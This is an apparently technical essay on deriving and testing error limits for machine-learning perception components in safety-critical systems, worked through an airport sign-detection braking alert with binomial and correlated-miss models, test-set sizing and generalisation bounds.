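Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these examples do not meet the conditions for this kind of model. *Guidelines for statistical testing* deals with stored information by counting it as part of the input. The program with the counter then has 65,536 inputs, one for each counter value, and fails on one of them, so its long-run failure probability is 1 in 65,536. That figure is correct even though the failures are evenly spaced and a test of the first 1,000 runs would find none.

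The argument about stored information barely applies to the network in the braking system. Pai notes that the network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current image. The post-processing stores earlier results, so engineers should treat a sequence of images as one input for the component as a whole.

The argument about changing surroundings applies fully to learnt models. A failure probability predicts future failures only if inputs keep occurring with the frequencies the calculation assumes. Pai therefore treats the miss probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

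### Which errors matter for safety

A failure probability that counts every wrong answer measures performance and may have nothing to do with safety. If the sign-detecting network also sorted its images by weather to help developers choose training data, it could sort many of them wrongly without endangering anyone. But a missed sign in front of a taxiing aircraft can lead to a missing alert.

Pai uses the fault tree to identify which performance requirements are safety-related. A requirement is safety-related if breaking it would cause or contribute to a failure condition, and engineers must be able to trace it to a quantitative safety objective or another safety requirement. The probability that matters for safety is therefore a sum over only the errors that can contribute to the failure condition in question. The statistical method stays the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability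 Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, likewise treat safety claims as reliability claims about safety-relevant failures.

According to the helicopter study, the aviation machine-learning standard ED-324 requires a component to generalise, meaning that it must meet its performance requirements on data from outside the sample used to develop it. If those requirements come from a safety objective, poor generalisation breaks a safety requirement. A network that is safety-related in an aircraft could be harmless in a photo library, where its performance requirements serve only to keep images organised.

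*Guidelines for statistical testing* points out that software can do damage only through its effect on its surroundings, so developers of a component meant for several different systems may not know in advance which failures are unsafe. They often have to assume that all of them are, which is cautious but can make the safety target harder to meet than necessary.

Differences in vocabulary can also hide the distinction. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) warns that statisticians use "risk" to mean generalisation error, which is not what safety engineers mean by the word. A model with a low statistical risk may still pose a high safety risk, since zero-one loss counts a missed pedestrian and a needless stop as equally bad.

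### How the argument developed

Kaindl and Kramer set out the link between generalisation error and system safety in 2020. They wanted learnt components to have explicit probability estimates, unlike conventional software under ISO 26262. They started from generalisation bounds in learning theory, which guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the true error is no higher than the measured error plus a margin. Developers would train a model, measure its errors in controlled experiments and calculate the bound. If the bound was too high, they would add data and train again.

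Safety engineers would then work out how a model error could lead to a hazard and use the bound to derive a bound on the probability of that hazard. The result would have to stay below the tolerable hazard rate, the railway industry's counterpart to a quantitative safety objective. Kaindl and Kramer distinguished an error, which is a wrong answer, from a failure, in which the component can no longer do its job at all. They therefore added that engineers must also allow for breakdowns of the computer running the model.

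Kaindl and Kramer called this a vision paper, and it contains no worked example. They acknowledged that the available bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. They also recognised that adding difficult cases to the training data could make it less like the inputs met in use, which would undermine the bound. They hoped that safety cases for learnt components might one day be better than those for conventional software, which usually contain no probability calculation. However, calculating a failure probability does not strengthen a safety case if the probability is too high. Good evidence that a program is correct may justify more trust than a precise measurement showing that a network misses 5% of signs.

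Later work filled in parts of the proposal. Delseny and colleagues, a group drawn largely from the French aerospace, rail and car industries, suggested in 2021 that a system's specification should include the model's acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) used error rates to calculate a hazard rate for driverless freight trains. It starts with image classifiers that are wrong 2% to 10% of the time. A module that combines two channels then has a 0.16% to 0.5% probability of missing an obstacle without detecting the fault. The design uses three such modules and brakes the train as soon as they disagree, so a dangerous miss requires all three to be wrong together. The calculation assumes that the modules err independently.

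Pai makes the same connection as Kaindl and Kramer between a model's errors and the safety of the whole system, but does not cite them. Pai's paper adds the proof and justifies the probability that its fault tree assigns to insufficient performance. Kaindl and Kramer start with a trained model and check whether the resulting hazard is rare enough, whereas Pai starts with the safety objective and derives the model's maximum allowable error rate.

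## How does a safety target become an error limit for a model?

Pai derives the network's error limit by converting the safety target per flight into a limit per sign, and then into a limit per image. The example is the braking system that alerts a pilot who taxis towards a "No Entry" sign.

### From a flight hour to a single sign

A missing alert is a minor failure condition, so its quantitative safety objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dmitriev and colleagues, who carried out the original safety assessment, assumed an average flight of four hours, which makes the objective 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. In their fault tree, they allocated a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to missed signs.

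They also assumed that an aircraft passes two "No Entry" signs per flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calls this figure a limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft passes one sign while taxiing to the runway and the other while taxiing to the gate after landing.

Dividing by two is safe even if the two misses have a common cause, because the chance of missing at least one of the two signs is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The limit for each sign does depend on the airport. If aircraft passed four signs per flight, the allowed chance of missing each one would be only 10⁻⁴.

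### From a single sign to a single image

The system has about 1.2 seconds to recognise a sign when the aircraft is taxiing at its maximum speed of 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the 3 seconds the pilot may take to react and another 20 while braking, so the alert must sound at least 66 metres before the sign. The network has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres for recognition. The post-processing uses 12 images from those 1.2 seconds, which implies about ten images per second.

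Pai requires at least 6 detections among the 12 images, in any order, to confirm a sign. The pilot gets no alert if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. To calculate how often this happens, Pai assumes that the network has the same miss probability, p, on every image and that a miss on one image makes a miss on the next neither more nor less likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

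```
P(no alert) = Σ C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k)     (sum over k = 7, 8, ..., 12)

p        = miss probability for one image
k        = number of images in which the network misses the sign
C(12, k) = number of ways to choose k images out of 12
```

For a network that misses the sign in 10% of images, the calculation is:

```
k = 7          792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵  =  4.68 × 10⁻⁵
k = 8          495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴  =  0.32 × 10⁻⁵
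k = 9 to 12                          0.02 × 10⁻⁵
                                     ------------
P(no alert)                          5.02 × 10⁻⁵
```

This is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, so that is the limit for p. On these assumptions, the component can meet its target of missing no more than one sign in 5,000 with a network that misses the sign in about one image in eight.

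The limit depends heavily on how many detections the post-processing demands. The table shows what the formula gives for three possible rules.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Chance of no alert if p = 0.1 | Highest permitted p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.124 |
| 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.173 |

Pai solves the equation with a graph and gets slightly higher limits, 0.087 for the top row and 0.177 for the bottom row. Requiring fewer detections for an alert lets developers use a weaker network, but it also means that fewer mistaken detections are enough to cause a false alert.

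### The resulting requirements

Pai turns the calculation into ten requirements. Several state the same limit for both misses and detections, so the table combines them.

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Probability of failing to confirm a sign below 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Post-processing | Confirm a sign after 6 or more detections in 12 images, reject it after 7 or more misses |
| Network | Miss probability of at most 0.1 per image |
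| Network | Share of misses in a set of 12 images of at most 0.187 |
| Network | Generalisation error of at most 0.124 |
| Network on test data | False negative rate of at most 0.1, or recall of at least 0.9 |

The generalisation error in this table covers only images that contain a sign, so it equals the miss probability. At the limit of 0.124, the component would just meet its objective. Developers aim for 0.1, which leaves some room for a test result that underestimates the network's error.

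The average number of misses plus one standard deviation is 2.24 in 12 images, which gives the figure of 0.187. This cannot be a strict limit for every sign, because a network that misses 10% of images at random will miss three or more out of 12 at about one sign in nine, and the component will still confirm nearly all of those signs.

Dmitriev and colleagues had set a looser limit for the same system. They required 5 detections and allowed a miss probability of 0.19, which they calculated with a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events. Pai finds little justification for using that approximation here. For their figures, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit for one sign. Meeting that limit with 5 detections requires a miss probability of at most about 0.17.

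Engineers have made a similar calculation for cars. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, started from an estimate that human drivers have a severe accident about once in 100,000 hours. They set a target ten times better, one collision per million hours. A perception error causes a collision only in a dangerous situation, for example if the car fails to see a stationary vehicle ahead, so they multiplied two quantities:

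```
collision rate = rate of perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation
```

Oboril and colleagues used recordings of traffic on German motorways to estimate how often dangerous situations arise, and concluded that the perception error rate had to stay below 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the rate of dangerous situations by the error rate requires errors to be no more common in dangerous situations than at other times. Heavy rain could break this assumption because it can both hide the car ahead and lengthen the braking distance. Pai's formula requires a different kind of independence, between successive images.

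### Misses that come in runs

Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If a sign is faded, or the sun is directly behind it, the network may miss it in all 12 images for the same reason, so the extra images add little protection.

Engineers can express this tendency as a correlation between the results on two images of the same sign. The correlation is 0 if a miss on one image says nothing about the other, and 1 if the network always misses the sign in both or in neither. A beta-binomial distribution extends the earlier formula to intermediate cases. It gives each sign its own miss probability, which stays the same for all 12 images of that sign, and lets this probability vary between signs:

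```
P(k misses) = C(12, k) × B(k + a, 12 − k + b) / B(a, b)

average miss probability           = a / (a + b)
correlation between any two images = 1 / (a + b + 1)

B = the beta function, a standard mathematical function
```

With a = 0.9 and b = 8.1, the average miss probability is still 0.1 and the correlation is also 0.1. For about 3 signs in 100, the network misses the sign in more than a third of the images that show it. It does better than its average on most of the others. Adding the probabilities of 7 to 12 misses gives the chance that the pilot gets no alert. The table gives this chance for several correlations, always with an average miss probability of 0.1.

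| Correlation | Chance of no alert | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | A quarter |
| 0.011 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | Equal |
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10⁻³ | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻² | 360 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

A correlation of about 0.01 uses up the whole safety margin and would be hard to notice in test data. At a correlation of 0.1, developers would have to reduce the average miss probability from 0.1 to about 0.009 to meet the objective, which means raising recall from 90% to over 99%.

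Taking more images does not solve the problem. If the misses were independent, the component could meet any target with enough images. But with a correlation of 0.1 in this model, the network misses about 3 signs in 1,000 in more than half of their images. A rule that requires detections in half the images will therefore fail for those signs however many images the camera takes. This failure rate is 15 times the limit.

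### What is known about runs of misses

Research on cars supports the idea that misses cluster but provides little to put into the formula. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated but gives no coefficient. In an example from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, a detector had been following a distant car using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It missed the car three times in a row and then found it again. Motro and Ghosh think it missed the car because the car was far away and its black paint absorbed the laser light, and neither of these changes much between measurements.

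Tracking software, which follows objects over time, can make serious errors if it assumes that a detector's misses are independent. Suppose the software calculates a 99.9% probability that a car is present, and the detector misses 5% of cars. If the software treats misses as independent, three in a row reduce that probability to 11%, and it may treat the car as gone. If it allows for misses that tend to persist briefly, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

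In Motro and Ghosh's tests, however, allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score only slightly, from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. They suggest that the strong detector had few unexplained misses left, because their software already took account of objects that block the view. The score also covers thousands of observations of ordinary traffic, so a failure that may happen at only one sign in 5,000 would hardly affect it.

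The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the overall number of misses. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a driverless car that followed another vehicle to a red light. They made the perception system miss the vehicle at random, and varied how often and for how long. Collisions became rarer as the share of time with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

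In the same study, however, frequent short gaps stopped the car from estimating the speed of a pedestrian crossing the road. The car then failed to predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake.

Piazzoni and colleagues generated the gaps with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the system missed the object a moment earlier. The same method can be applied to the airport sign. If half of all misses are followed by another miss and the average miss probability is still 0.1, the average gap lasts only two images, or a fifth of a second. Even so, the component would fail at about 1.1% of signs, more than 50 times the limit.

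Some of the same researchers later fitted such chains to real recordings. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 20-second scenes from the public nuScenes collection. They estimated how likely the software was to find or lose an object, depending on the object's position and how much of it was hidden. They report detection rates but not the probabilities of moving from a detection to a miss and back, which would give the correlation. Even those probabilities would not transfer directly to the braking system, because nuScenes labels objects only twice per second, and images a tenth of a second apart are probably more alike than images half a second apart.

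The correlation between misses also depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) considers a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, and so gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. Rain may disturb each measurement separately, so the study treats errors due to rain as independent. If the oncoming vehicle's surface reflects badly, the problem continues from one measurement to the next. The study therefore proposes relating errors in single images to a failure over the whole sequence with a separate calculation for each condition. Developers of a sign detector could do the same for rain, faded paint and low sun.

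Errors in rain are not always independent, though. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes an approach on a rainy night during which detection confidence rose slowly from near zero to about 0.68, then fell. In heavy rain with a partly hidden object, confidence rose late and was unstable.

### Can the calculation survive correlated misses?

Pai accepts that the network's results on successive images are not independent, because the images are correlated, but gives two reasons for keeping the binomial formula. First, the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, since they were derived from it. Second, the formula only helps engineers specify the requirements. To verify them, testers must use realistic image sequences, with whatever correlation these contain.

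The argument from construction holds only if misses are independent across images of the same sign. A network might recognise every image of nine signs out of ten and no image of the tenth. Its miss probability is then 0.1 and its recall is 0.9, so it satisfies the limits on miss probability, generalisation error and test results. The component still misses one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate.

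Pai also argues that requirements based on random misses are a tolerable worst case, because random misses lie between perfect performance and constant failure. This does not follow, because clustered misses are worse than random misses but better than constant failure, and a real detector's misses could easily be clustered.

The distinction between specifying and verifying is sound because the requirements include the objective itself, a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A component that passes a proper test of this requirement is good enough, however its misses are distributed. But the safety claim then depends on that test, and the limit per image adds very little support for the claim.

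The limit per image is not strictly necessary either. A network that missed every other image would have a miss probability of 0.5, but the component would still confirm every sign, with 6 detections out of 12. A real detector is unlikely to behave so regularly. Developers still need a target while choosing and training a network, before there is a complete component to test, and 0.1 is a reasonable starting point if they treat it as a minimum requirement.

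Testers must then count each approach to a sign, rather than each image, as one result. If they film 1,000 approaches and extract 12 images from each, they have 12,000 images but only 1,000 relevant results. They may have even less independent evidence if many of the approaches are to the same sign in the same light. The requirement per sign is therefore much harder to test than the requirement per image.

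Testing whole sequences also avoids assuming that post-processing will correct the network's mistakes. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) compared the output of tracking programs with the detections they had received. Most barely reduced the number of missed objects, and many increased it by 20% to 30%, because they removed some correct detections along with the false ones.

Driverless-car researchers already use some measures that apply to sequences. According to *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023), the nuScenes tracking task counts all missed images and reports the average length of the longest gap in seconds. Engineers can define the failure in terms of such gaps. In a case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stationary vehicle, its software loses track of the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses,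 and 5 more misses lead to a crash.

If misses are independent and the miss probability is 0.1, the chance that 14 misses in a row begin at any given image is 10⁻¹⁴. If half of all misses are followed by another, as in the earlier example, the chance is about 10⁻⁵, a billion times higher. The average miss rate is the same in both cases, so a developer who knew only that rate could not tell which chance applied to a given car.

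### False alarms

Pai analyses only taxi runs on which a "No Entry" sign is present, and assumes that the network can miss the sign but cannot raise a false alert. The fault tree includes false alerts under the same malfunction as missed signs, but the calculation gives the entire budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ to missed signs. If engineers reserved half of it for false alerts, the permitted miss probability would fall from 0.124 to 0.111. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic, and suggests a multinomial model, which would allow more than two outcomes per image.

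False detections matter because the system looks for signs throughout the taxi run. Suppose that the network wrongly reports a sign in 2% of images without one, the same rate as the stop-sign detector in the earlier example, and that these mistakes are independent. The chance of 6 or more mistakes in 12 consecutive images is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A ten-minute taxi run at ten images per second contains about 6,000 such sets, one starting at each image, so the chance of a false alert during the run is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the system needed only 5 detections, as Dmitriev and colleagues proposed, this limit would rise to about 1.3%.

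False detections also tend to persist in practice. Motro and Ghosh show a detector repeatedly reporting a vehicle where there is only a group of objects, including a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. The mistake disappears a few measurements later, when the view changes. When they made their tracking software keep a record of likely false objects, its score rose from 81.4 to 86.6 with the strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with the simpler one. These gains are far larger than those from allowing for persistent misses. In the braking system, a red panel that looked like a sign for 0.6 seconds would set off an alert.

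How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. Oboril and colleagues largely discount false alarms for motorway driving. In their data, a false alarm had noticeable consequences only if it lasted more than a second and made the car brake hard throughout. Even then, a one-second alarm at 130 kilometres per hour could cause a serious collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. A false alert in the cockpit is less dramatic than hard braking, but pilots who receive many may stop paying attention to real ones.

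### Models that output a number

Pai's derivation applies to a network that answers yes or no, and leaves regression, in which a model estimates a number, to future work. As with the helicopter's weight, engineers would first have to decide which errors count as failures, and the direction of an error can matter as much as its size. Suppose a model estimates the distance to a "No Entry" sign that is 70 metres away. The alert may come too late if the model reports 90 metres, but only comes early if it reports 50. A limit on the average error would treat these mistakes as equally bad because both are off by 20 metres.

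A fixed tolerance may not be enough, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. Oboril and colleagues count a distance error for a car following another vehicle only if it changes the safety decision:

```
estimated distance  >  required safe distance  >  true distance
```

The car then calculates that it has enough room when it does not. An error of 5 metres does not affect the decision when the vehicle ahead is 200 metres away, but it can change it near the safe distance. This rule classes each estimate as right or wrong, so engineers can again derive a limit from the safety objective.

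Measuring only whether a system detects an object can miss such errors. In their 2023 simulations, Piazzoni and colleagues compared perception with a camera alone against two setups that included lidar. All three had similar detection rates for a pedestrian stepping into the road. But the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs with the camera alone, and in none with lidar. Large errors in the position estimated by the camera-only setup kept the car from identifying the danger.

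*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, applies the idea of a tolerance to aviation. It proposes a metric called the exceedance rate, which measures how often a model's output exceeds an acceptable threshold. The thesis sets requirements for a global metric, a local metric and an operational tolerance, and tries them on a model that helps align a helicopter with a runway. It leaves the conversion into a failure probability per flight hour for later work.

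Correlation causes the same trouble for numbers as for detections. A component might average 12 distance estimates to reduce the error, but averaging removes only the part of the error that varies from image to image:

```
spread of the average = s × √( (1 + 11 × r) / 12 )

s = standard deviation of the error in one estimate
r = correlation between the errors in any two estimates
```

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and the system fails if the average over 12 images is more than 5 metres too long. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 1.4 metres and the system fails about 0.03% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is 2.1 metres and the system fails about 0.8% of the time. If the errors are identical in every image, for instance because the camera has shifted on its mounting,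 averaging does not reduce the spread and the system fails 16% of the time.

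## How much testing shows that the error rate is low enough?

A test only estimates a model's error rate, and a small test estimates it imprecisely. The stop-sign detector in the earlier example missed 10 of 200 signs, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 9%, so the true miss probability could be almost twice the measured one. The developers of the airport sign detector have a target of 0.1 and a limit of 0.124, so they need enough images to make the uncertainty smaller than the 0.024 gap.

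### What a test set estimates

The miss rate in a random sample estimates the miss probability for the population that testers sampled. Testers who filmed only at airport A in the earlier table would measure a miss rate of about 1.2% however many images they collected, and could not infer the 6% rate at airport B. Zhao and colleagues point out in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* that ordinary accuracy testing assumes the test set represents the operational profile, an assumption that rarely holds.

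They also object that a test set is a tiny fraction of all possible images and so supports only limited confidence. This objection is weaker, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a country of 300 million as in one of 5 million. The real difficulty is drawing a random sample. Pollsters can pick names at random from a register, but there is no register of the images that aircraft cameras will take next year.

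Developers must also keep the test data out of their design decisions. Suppose they train 50 versions of the stop-sign detector, each with a true miss probability of 5%, and test them all on the same 200 signs. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best one will typically miss only about 4 signs. Developers who choose that version will report a miss rate of about 2%, although its true rate is still 5%. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, accept that developers may evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that without careful control the test loses its intended guarantee.

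### From a tolerance to a number of images

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that a measured rate is far from the true one:

```
Pr( |measured rate − true rate| > ε )  ≤  2 × e^(−2nε²)

n = number of independent samples
ε = tolerance, the largest acceptable difference
```

If δ is the highest acceptable value for the right-hand side, solving for n gives the number of samples. Pai uses a tolerance of 0.012 and a δ of 10⁻³:

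```
n  ≥  ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)
   =  ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²)
   =  7.6009 / 0.000288
   =  26,392.02, so 26,393 samples
```

The tolerance is half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and the other half is a safety margin. If the network misses no more than 10% of signs in a test of this size, its true miss probability is at most 0.112, unless the testers drew one of the rare misleading samples.

Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the two numbers measure different things. The objective limits how often alerts fail per flight hour, while δ is the chance that the testers draw an unrepresentative set of images. They draw the set only once, and if it is too easy, every aircraft carries a network that is worse than the testers believe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this may be acceptable, but that does not follow from the safety objective.

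Pai calls 26,393 a pessimistic figure and suggests the normal approximation as an alternative. It treats the measured rate as following a bell curve around the true rate:

```
n  ≈  z² × p × (1 − p) / ε²
   =  3.29² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.012²
   ≈  6,800 samples

z = 3.29, the number of standard deviations that a bell curve
    exceeds, in either direction, with probability 10⁻³
p = the expected miss rate
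```

Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most between samples. The approximation accounts for the smaller variation at rates near 10%. It is accurate here because a test of this size would produce hundreds of misses, but it becomes unreliable when testers expect only a handful.

The tolerance matters more than the choice of formula, because halving it quadruples the number of samples required. If Pai had used the whole difference of 0.024 as the tolerance, Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 6,600 images. Developers also need a network slightly better than the target, because one with a true miss probability of exactly 0.1 would fail the test about half the time. With a true miss probability of 0.096, a network would pass a test of 26,393 images about 99% of the time.

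### Images from the same approach

These formulas count independent samples, which successive video images are not. The effect on the sample size depends on the correlation between misses on the same sign. With 12 images per approach and a correlation of r between any two of them, testers need about 1 + 11 × r times as many images:

| Correlation | Images needed | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
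| 0 | 26,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.1 | 55,400 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 172,000 | 14,300 |
| 1 | 317,000 | 26,400 |

Testers who do not know the correlation can treat the share of misses in each approach as a single sample. Hoeffding's inequality then applies whatever the correlation, but they need 26,393 approaches that are independent of each other.

Large test sets take a lot of work to collect and label. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a study for the FAA, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe a system from the Swiss company Daedalean that uses neural networks to locate a runway in camera images. They calculate that collecting a million test images at six per second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that 20 professional annotators would need about six weeks to label them. A camera running at 30 images per second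 would collect the million in 9 hours, but the images would be less diverse.

Balduzzi and colleagues also estimated how much time must pass between two images before the network's errors on them count as uncorrelated. If that interval were five seconds, the million images from 46 hours would be equivalent to only about 33,000 independent ones. Their worked example uses a million samples to bound the average error in each of six measurements of the runway's position in the image. It shows how the method works but is not evidence about the system, because they took the errors from validation data, assumed that a test set of a million images had given the same values, and left out one runway on which the network was clearly biased.

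### Why training data cannot take the place of test data

Pai suggests that the same procedure could set the size of the training set. The plain inequality does not justify this, because it applies only to a model fixed before the data are drawn. Training uses the data to search a vast number of possible models for one that does well on them. A network that memorised its training images would have a training error of zero, which would be a poor estimate of its error in use however many images there were.

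The inequality can allow for a choice between models if the number of candidates is known. The chance that the measured rate is misleading for at least one of K candidates is at most K times the chance for a single one, a rule called the union bound:

```
n  ≥  ln(2K / δ) / (2ε²)
```

For 100 candidates, fixed in advance and compared on the same test set, the requirement rises modestly, from 26,393 images to about 42,400. But training a small network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, selects one of 2 to the power of 32 million possible networks. The formula then requires about 77 billion training images. With only 26,393, it guarantees only that the true miss rate exceeds the training rate by no more than 2,050 percentage points. Statisticians call this bound vacuous, because no miss rate can exceed 100%. Pai mentions the union bound, but the formula in the paper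 has no term for the number of candidates, so it is valid only for a model chosen without using the data.

Learning theorists have looked for better ways to measure how freely a training algorithm can choose. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) lists several families of these generalisation bounds. Some measure how complicated a pattern the whole class of models could fit, and others measure how much the trained model changes if one training example changes. PAC-Bayes bounds add a penalty to the training error. One common form is:

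```
true error  ≤  training error + √( (D + ln(2√n / δ)) / (2n) )

D = distance between the trained model and a starting guess
    that the developers fixed before seeing the data
```

The formula applies to a model whose parameters vary randomly around their trained values. D replaces the logarithm of the number of candidates and measures how much the distribution of models changes during training. If that change is small, the penalty can be small even for a network with millions of parameters.

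Bounds on the error rate that are computed from training data let developers use all their data for training. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) explains that these bounds are often loose, whereas bounds from test data are tight but use up examples that could have improved the model.

### What aviation studies found about these bounds

In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean published a joint report on neural networks in safety-critical avionics. As Balduzzi and colleagues summarise it, the classical generalisation bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks, which have more parameters than training examples and yet perform well on new data. Newer bounds are not vacuous, but they are still weak. In one case, researchers could guarantee an accuracy of just over 5% for an image classifier that got 65% of its validation images right.

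Balduzzi and colleagues therefore recommend a large test set for guaranteeing performance. They reserve the complexity-based bounds for warning developers that a model may be too complex or may have memorised its data. They compare testing the model to running a conventional program, and using the bounds to inspecting its code. The second joint report, by Cima and colleagues, covered other topics, which EASA (2021) lists as the deployment of models on aircraft hardware, explainability and system safety assessment.

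*EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect and two French partners, tried selected bounds on aviation tasks, including collision avoidance for drones and transcribing air traffic control speech. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. According to the study, some measures based on the size of a network's internal numbers are also negatively correlated with generalisation, so a developer who relied on them could choose the worse model.

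The gap between PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds from test data has narrowed on standard research data. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) compares the two in 11 cases, and the bound from test data was tighter in 10 of them. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the test error was 1.04%, the bound from test data was 1.20% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55%. For a network that classifies small photographs, the three figures were 25.2%, 25.8% and 29.0%. These PAC-Bayes bounds also got their starting guess from part of the data, so much of their strength comes from splitting the data, much as ordinary testing does.

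According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from separate test data. Developers of a sign detector therefore have no good substitute for a test set.

### Testing the whole component

Testers can check the objective per sign, a failure probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴, directly by counting approaches. If the component fails on a share p of signs, the chance that it confirms n signs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. They need n to be large enough that a component at the limit would rarely manage it:

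```
(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ  ≤  0.05
n  ≥  ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998)  ≈  15,000
```

About 15,000 independent approaches without a failure are enough to claim with 95% confidence that the component meets the objective. This number is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure probability. The 95% means that a component exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this component has a 95% chance of meeting the objective.

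Testers can still support the claim if the component fails, but they need more approaches, about 23,700 in total with one failure and about 31,500 with two. They should expect some failures even from a good component. The binomial formula predicts that a network at the target of 0.1 would fail at only one sign in 20,000, and such a component would have less than an even chance of getting through 15,000 approaches without a failure.

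At two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights. A manufacturer could record these on video from aircraft already in service, with the alert switched off. The number is manageable because a missing alert is only a minor failure condition.

### Rarer failures

The same rule gives the operating time needed for each grade of severity, always without a failure and at 95% confidence:

| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure | Continuous operation of one aircraft |
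|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about three and a half years to complete the testing for the hazardous case and about 340 years for the catastrophic case.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also argued that running several independently written programs would not avoid the problem. Engineers could multiply the programs' failure probabilities, as they do for two warning lights, only if the programs failed independently, and confirming this at the required level would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to several neural networks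 trained for the same task.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for some period without a failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for the same period again without a failure is only about one half. Engineers who want to claim much higher reliability than they have observed need strong evidence from sources other than testing.

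For conventional software, that evidence is an understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby state that to claim less than one failure in a billion demands, one needs near-complete knowledge of how the system works and how it could cause harm. They consider this knowledge currently unattainable for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect its workings in enough detail. The same calculation of how much testing is needed therefore applies to a learnt component, but without the main evidence that supplements testing for conventional software.

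### How far robotaxis have got

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate for human driving in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one.

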